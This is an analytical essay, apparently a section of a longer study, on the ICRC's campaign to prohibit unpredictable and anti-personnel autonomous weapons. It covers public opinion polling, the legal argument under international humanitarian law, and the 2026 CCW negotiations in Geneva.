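The Martens Clause refers to the public conscience as well as humanity, and philosophers cannot use argument to establish what the public thinks. The ICRC warned that public opinion "does not necessarily equal public conscience", but it treated polls as a possible sign of that conscience.

In an early poll, reported in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the political scientist Charli Carpenter had the polling company YouGov tell 1,000 Americans that several nations were developing weapons that could choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop". YouGov then asked how they felt about the trend towards using such weapons in war. Of these respondents, 55% were opposed (39% strongly and 16% somewhat), 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure. Carpenter also asked for reasons, and reported in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous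 Weapons* (2013), on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, that supporters most often wanted to protect American troops. Opposition was nevertheless highest among troops on active duty.

In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Michael Horowitz called this survey "path-breaking" and the starting point for his own research. He first asked a similar question without any context, and 48% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons while 38% supported them. Opposition was lower among respondents he told to assume that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

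Carpenter objected, in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), that Horowitz had tested only the weapons' advantages and had not asked respondents to imagine them malfunctioning or killing civilians. Carpenter also argued that conscience restrains people from doing what would benefit them, so an experiment that offers them a benefit measures how easily they give in, not what they believe is right. The first criticism is sound. The second is only partly sound, because people can also change their minds for moral reasons, and Carpenter accepted that saving civilians would be such a reason.

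*Algorithmic Aversion* tested that reason in 2022. In the study, 999 Americans imagined a UN-mandated force attacking a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village, and chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone. With no information about errors, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when participants were told that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. The odds rose another tenfold, which works out to roughly 60% support, when participants were told that the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to make this mistake. Mentioning officers who would be accountable made no significant difference, and concern about dignity had only a limited association with people's choices.

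This is awkward for the ICRC because much of the public's dislike seems to come from a belief that machines make more mistakes, an objection that better technology could remove. In a separate sample of 300, people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets 55% of the time, against 37% for the piloted one. Still, most people preferred the human pilot when the risks were equal, so the belief about mistakes does not fully explain the dislike.

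International polls have found majorities similar to Carpenter's. In 2017 the polling company Ipsos found 56% opposed and 24% in favour across 25 countries. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) put opposition at 61% and support at 22%, although half of Indians were in favour and Israelis were evenly split at 41%. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reported that 62% of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries were opposed in December 2020 and 21% were in favour. Campaigners commissioned these later polls, and in some countries the samples did not represent the whole population. Among the opponents in 2020, 66% believed the weapons would "cross a moral line" and 53% believed they would be unaccountable. People may sincerely hold such beliefs and still choose the machine when told it will kill fewer civilians.

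The newest surveys are less uniform. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey from January 2026 in which 9,000 people in nine countries rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. A system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention" was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question called it a "defense system", which may have made it sound more acceptable.

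Two American polls from March 2026 used harsher or vaguer wording. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted for an advocacy group, asked 2,200 adults whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide "on their own" to take a human life, and 57% disagreed while 29% agreed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% of 1,397 adults opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it, but respondents were not told whether a human would approve the attack. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when respondents imagined another country building them.

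Together the polls are good evidence that people in many countries are uneasy about machines killing without supervision. But they only weakly support calling that unease a "dictate", because the size of the majority, and sometimes whether there is one at all, depends on what pollsters tell people about civilians, troops and rivals.

### Blinding lasers and the evidence of past treaties

The ICRC also looked for evidence of the public conscience in how people had responded to earlier weapons. Doctors documented injuries, victims testified, veterans and religious leaders campaigned, and states eventually made treaties. This evidence has an advantage over polls because signing a treaty, unlike answering a poll, requires giving something up.

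The ban on blinding lasers is the most relevant example, because states adopted it before the weapons were in general use. In 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to Protocol IV, which prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The ICRC welcomed it as a "victory of civilization over barbarity". The protocol is narrow, so armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can blind someone by accident.

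Opposition to blinding laser weapons came from self-interest as well as conscience. The ICRC reports that the military's reflections on the risks to its own soldiers were critical in that debate, and an officer could easily picture a battalion returning home blind. Autonomous weapons leave no distinctive injury, so opponents have to persuade governments that a death is worse because of how the decision to kill was made. Carpenter found opposition to autonomous weapons among active-duty troops, which suggests that some soldiers might agree.

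Treaties are also a biased sample of what people have condemned, because they cover only the cases in which enough governments were willing to act. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that calls the use of nuclear weapons "abhorrent to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", but the nuclear powers did not join and kept their weapons. By contrast, governments could give up blinding lasers without losing much military advantage. By 2018, as the ICRC noted, the major powers were increasingly interested in military AI and already had projects to recognise targets with machine learning.

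## 2019 to 2026: from a moral question to proposed treaty rules

By 2018 the ICRC had ethical reasons for keeping humans in control of attacks, but it had not told governments what rules should follow. It next worked on what control requires in practice. At the expert group's meeting in March, the ICRC (2019) warned again about the humanitarian consequences of losing human control over the use of force. In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2019) said that an operator supervising an autonomous weapon needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical control for taking over or switching the weapon off.

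In November 2019 the CCW's members endorsed guiding principles confirming that IHL applies to these weapons. Governments commenting on the principles in 2020 often said that the law requires humans to judge the particular context of an attack. Neither the principles nor the comments settled which weapons make such judgement impossible.

### The position of May 2021

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt a treaty that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons and restrict all others. Its president, Peter Maurer, presented the proposal to diplomats in an online briefing, published as *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*.

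The first prohibition covers unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The reason is mainly legal, since an attacker who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot aim it at a military target, which makes its effects indiscriminate.

The second prohibition covers autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. In its position, also printed in its journal, the ICRC (2022) justified this first on ethical grounds and then by the need to protect civilians and combatants who can no longer fight. It left out the "perhaps" it had used in its 2018 report.

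All other autonomous weapons would stay lawful within limits. The Council of Delegates (2022), a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, lists limits on targets, duration, geographic scope, scale and situations of use, and requirements for human-machine interaction. In practice, an army could use such a weapon only against things like tanks or radars, for a short time, in a small area without civilians, and with somebody able to stop it.

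Most armies already worked within similar limits, and the ICRC adds that they sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out of the area. Under the proposal, governments would therefore give up future options more than existing equipment. That makes it easy to accept for a government content with its current weapons, but harder for one developing loitering munitions to search for targets over a wide area.

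### Three weapons under the proposed rules

The proposal would allow a ship's anti-missile gun. The gun's behaviour is well understood, and a missile is always a military object. The sailor turns on the automatic mode for a limited time, usually with no civilians nearby. Supervision is the weakest point, because a missile may arrive too fast for anyone to consider each shot. The sailor therefore exercises control mainly by deciding when to turn the automatic mode on and off. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told journalists in 2026 that ship defences had caused casualties among combatants, according to the UN (2026). The proposal would still allow the gun because its target is an object.

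Suppose an army releases fifty drones to hunt for armoured vehicles, and the drones share what they find and adjust their targeting as they go. The ICRC would prohibit this swarm as unpredictable, even though the vehicles are permissible targets. A weapon that learns during an attack may use force in circumstances its user did not foresee, and complex swarms can behave in ways that no single drone would. The user could at best estimate the probability of various outcomes. The ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could then direct the weapon or limit its effects as the law requires, and compares using an unpredictable weapon to "blind firing".

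Artillery shells also scatter, so probability alone cannot be the problem. But gunners can measure that scatter in advance, and it does not change with what the shells encounter. If engineers trained the drones' software and froze it before use, the learning argument would no longer apply. The ICRC would still ask whether the user understood the software well enough to predict what the drones would attack, and reasonable people could disagree about how much understanding is enough.

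A sentry gun that fires when its sensors detect a human figure would be illegal however accurate it was. An army could keep the gun if a soldier had to authorise each shot. Because the prohibition covers use as well as design, an army could not avoid it by buying an anti-vehicle gun and setting it to fire at people. Enforcing this would be difficult because, as Gisel pointed out, soldiers can operate some weapons either remotely or autonomously, so an inspector examining a gun may not be able to tell how they will use it.

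### The appeals of 2023 and 2026

The ICRC took the proposal to a wider public in October 2023, when its new president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on governments to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as "a moral line that we must not cross". In 2015 the ICRC had asked whether machines could acceptably make such decisions, and if so when, but it now ruled this out for weapons aimed at people.

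The appeal was less carefully worded on software. It described machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself" and called it unacceptably dangerous to let such algorithms control autonomous weapons. Read literally, this would rule out a ship's gun whose software had learned to recognise missiles before the ship left port and never changed afterwards. The ICRC's later legal argument is narrower and better, because it depends on whether the user can predict the weapon's effects.

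No treaty negotiations had begun by 25 August 2026, when Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" and, in the text published by the ICRC, urged states to use the CCW's Review Conference in November to start negotiating. Gisel stressed that the ICRC was not seeking to ban all autonomous weapons, only two categories that he called "the most unacceptable" (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*).

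Gisel also told journalists that there was no confirmed evidence of fully autonomous weapons being used to target people, although developments pointed that way. But the ICRC's own definition includes mines, and anti-personnel mines have for generations killed the people who trigger them, so Gisel presumably meant newer weapons. The comparison with mines helps the ICRC in one respect, because most states have already accepted a treaty against one weapon that a person's presence sets off.

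### The legal case of 2025

In October 2025 the ICRC published a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, and in December a revised version with editorial changes and an executive summary. The paper recommends the same two prohibitions as in 2021 but excludes the ethical concerns and the Martens Clause from its scope. The ICRC had not abandoned either, and in a March 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General it still invoked the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Both phrases also appear in the December summary, as things that future practice might undermine, but the legal analysis does not depend on them.

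This had a diplomatic advantage, because the United States had asked in 2015 to keep law and ethics separate, and a government that finds "human dignity" too vague still has to obey the rule of distinction.

The ICRC's legal argument begins with the premise that people have to apply the law. Some rules on attack expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. People who use an autonomous weapon do not choose the individual strikes, so they can make their legal assessment only before they activate it. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins. The ICRC proposes that each strike is a separate attack that starts at activation, and cites the CCW's protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attack from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

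Commanders must therefore be satisfied, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. In 2014 Docherty argued that this judgement must be made at the moment of attack. The ICRC accepts a judgement at activation, but sets a standard so demanding that only narrowly limited missions can meet it.

Commanders can perhaps meet this standard for warships, because a warship remains a warship, but people can gain or lose protection within seconds. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one lifting a rifle to fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium regard it as surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still or make confused gestures because of the pain, and attacking that soldier is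 illegal in either case.

Deciding whether a civilian may be attacked is no easier. In the ICRC's example, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same actions whatever the thief's motive, but the law treats the motives differently. If the thief wants to sell the weapons for personal gain, the law still protects the thief from attack. If the theft is meant to help the enemy, it counts as taking part in the fighting, and soldiers may attack the thief during the theft.

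The ICRC adds that using such weapons in large numbers could violate the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. If a swarm cannot recognise the wounded, it may keep striking them until they are dead. For these reasons, the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which targeting people with autonomous weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

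This is a strong argument against the machines of 2025, but it brings back a problem the ICRC had tried to avoid in 2018, when it gave less weight to technical shortcomings because technology might overcome them. A machine that recognised surrender more reliably than a frightened young soldier would weaken much of the argument based on surrender and wounds. The ICRC could reply that the law still requires a human to determine whether the attack is lawful, however good the machine is. But commanders already rely on instruments, and it is not obvious why they could never rely on one they had tested thoroughly for this purpose. The ethical argument did not have this weakness, though it persuaded fewer governments.

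### Who makes the decision

Because its grounds had changed, the ICRC also came to describe an attack differently. In 2015 it asked about machines making life-and-death decisions, and in 2018 it wrote of decisions that humans had "functionally" delegated to machines. In 2025 it said that "some proponents" of the weapons talk of machines deciding, and replied that the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack "is always made by a human". Israel had made much the same point ten years earlier, in objecting to the ICRC's own wording.

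The two descriptions are compatible if they concern different decisions. An officer decides to launch the weapon, and its software then determines what it hits and when. The older wording emphasizes that no person made the second decision. The newer wording is safer from a lawyer's point of view because it identifies someone who is answerable for the result, whereas an officer who could say that the machine decided would have an excuse.

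The ICRC did not adopt its legal paper's language in its public statements. Its appeal of August 2026 still referred to machines targeting humans, and the December summary referred to losing human control in "decisions over life and death".

### The treaty wording of August 2026

That August the expert group was considering a draft report that listed possible elements for an agreement. In *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and asked governments to add two sentences.

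One proposed rule would prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also cover a weapon whose target profile, the description its sensor data is matched against, otherwise represents a person. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. The test is what sets the weapon off, so nobody has to determine whether a machine has made a decision.

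The other sentence would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". IHL also allows attacks on civilian objects that have become military targets because of their location or the enemy's current or intended use of them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. The bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers. If an officer activates a weapon to look for that type of bus, and the weapon finds it an hour later, the passengers may be people going to work.

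A tank does not change its character in this way, so the risk is much lower. But the restriction has a military disadvantage. If an army's enemy travelled in ordinary trucks, the army could not use autonomous weapons against the trucks, even when they were full of soldiers. It would have to use weapons that let a person choose each target.

The ICRC's reasons also included risks outside war. Police or security forces might use anti-personnel autonomous weapons, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Criminals and terrorists might also acquire them. Improvements in accuracy weaken these arguments less, because a more accurate weapon is also more useful to someone who intends to misuse it.

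According to the ICRC, the restriction to military objectives by nature had already appeared in the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, but the chair's later draft left it out. Under that earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states were also to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring lethal autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL.

### The expert group's report

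The group had been working since 2024 under a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's final session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition had put any agreement in doubt. The group did adopt a report by consensus, but it was much weaker than the draft.

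Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the result to diplomats the following week. He named what he saw as its main achievements, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said states had agreed for the first time on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. They had also affirmed that IHL applies, that complying with it requires control and human judgement, and that people remain accountable, and they had listed ways to reduce risks during a weapon's development and use.

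Other delegations pointed out omissions from the final text. Brazil regretted that it no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, all of which had been in every earlier draft. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement that humans authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland, which had echoed the ICRC's moral question in 2015, was disappointed that the group had removed the reference to the role of ethical perspectives. The ICRC noted that a prohibition on unpredictable weapons had received broad support but was left out, as was one on anti-personnel weapons.

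The *Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed for these cuts in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and outside observers gone. According to Xinhua's summary, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), the two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The deletions reportedly included human review of targets identified by an AI system. Several of them resembled safeguards in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which President Trump had ordered it to update in June. The United States was therefore declining to accept as international rules some conditions it had set for itself and could still change.

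American diplomats, by contrast, told the September meeting that the gaps existed because the group had run out of time on some questions, such as when states should review a modified weapon. They asked for a mandate lasting several years. They also wanted to explain in more detail how existing law applies and to voluntarily exchange information about national practice.

Russia said more directly that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It thought the weapons could reduce harm and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. This reply has some force against the ICRC's legal paper, because a government can ask why it needs a treaty if existing law already forbids the worst uses. The ICRC answers that states interpret the general rules differently and that some of its proposals go beyond current law. The first point is convincing, because governments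 had just spent three years disagreeing about what those rules require.

The ICRC called the report "a missed opportunity", though "far from a dead end", and opposed another round of discussion. Its delegate said that the group's mandate was finished and that the only sensible next step was to create the instrument whose elements the group had formulated.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

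The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. By midweek, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 18 November the ICRC warned that states had to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The leading proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

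Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, favours a treaty, and bases some of the account on what delegates said in the corridors. On Friday the proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still contained an instruction for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three.

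On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be binding. Ziegler stresses in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

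This is a small advance on the previous mandate, because the group now has to produce an instrument and not just elements of one. But the decision does not require the instrument to prohibit anything. It leaves open whether autonomous weapons may target people, how predictable they must be, and whether the instrument will be legally binding. Since the group works by consensus, Russia or the United States can block any answer to these questions.

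Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A group of willing governments could write a stronger treaty, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. But Singapore had told the September meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons did not join it.
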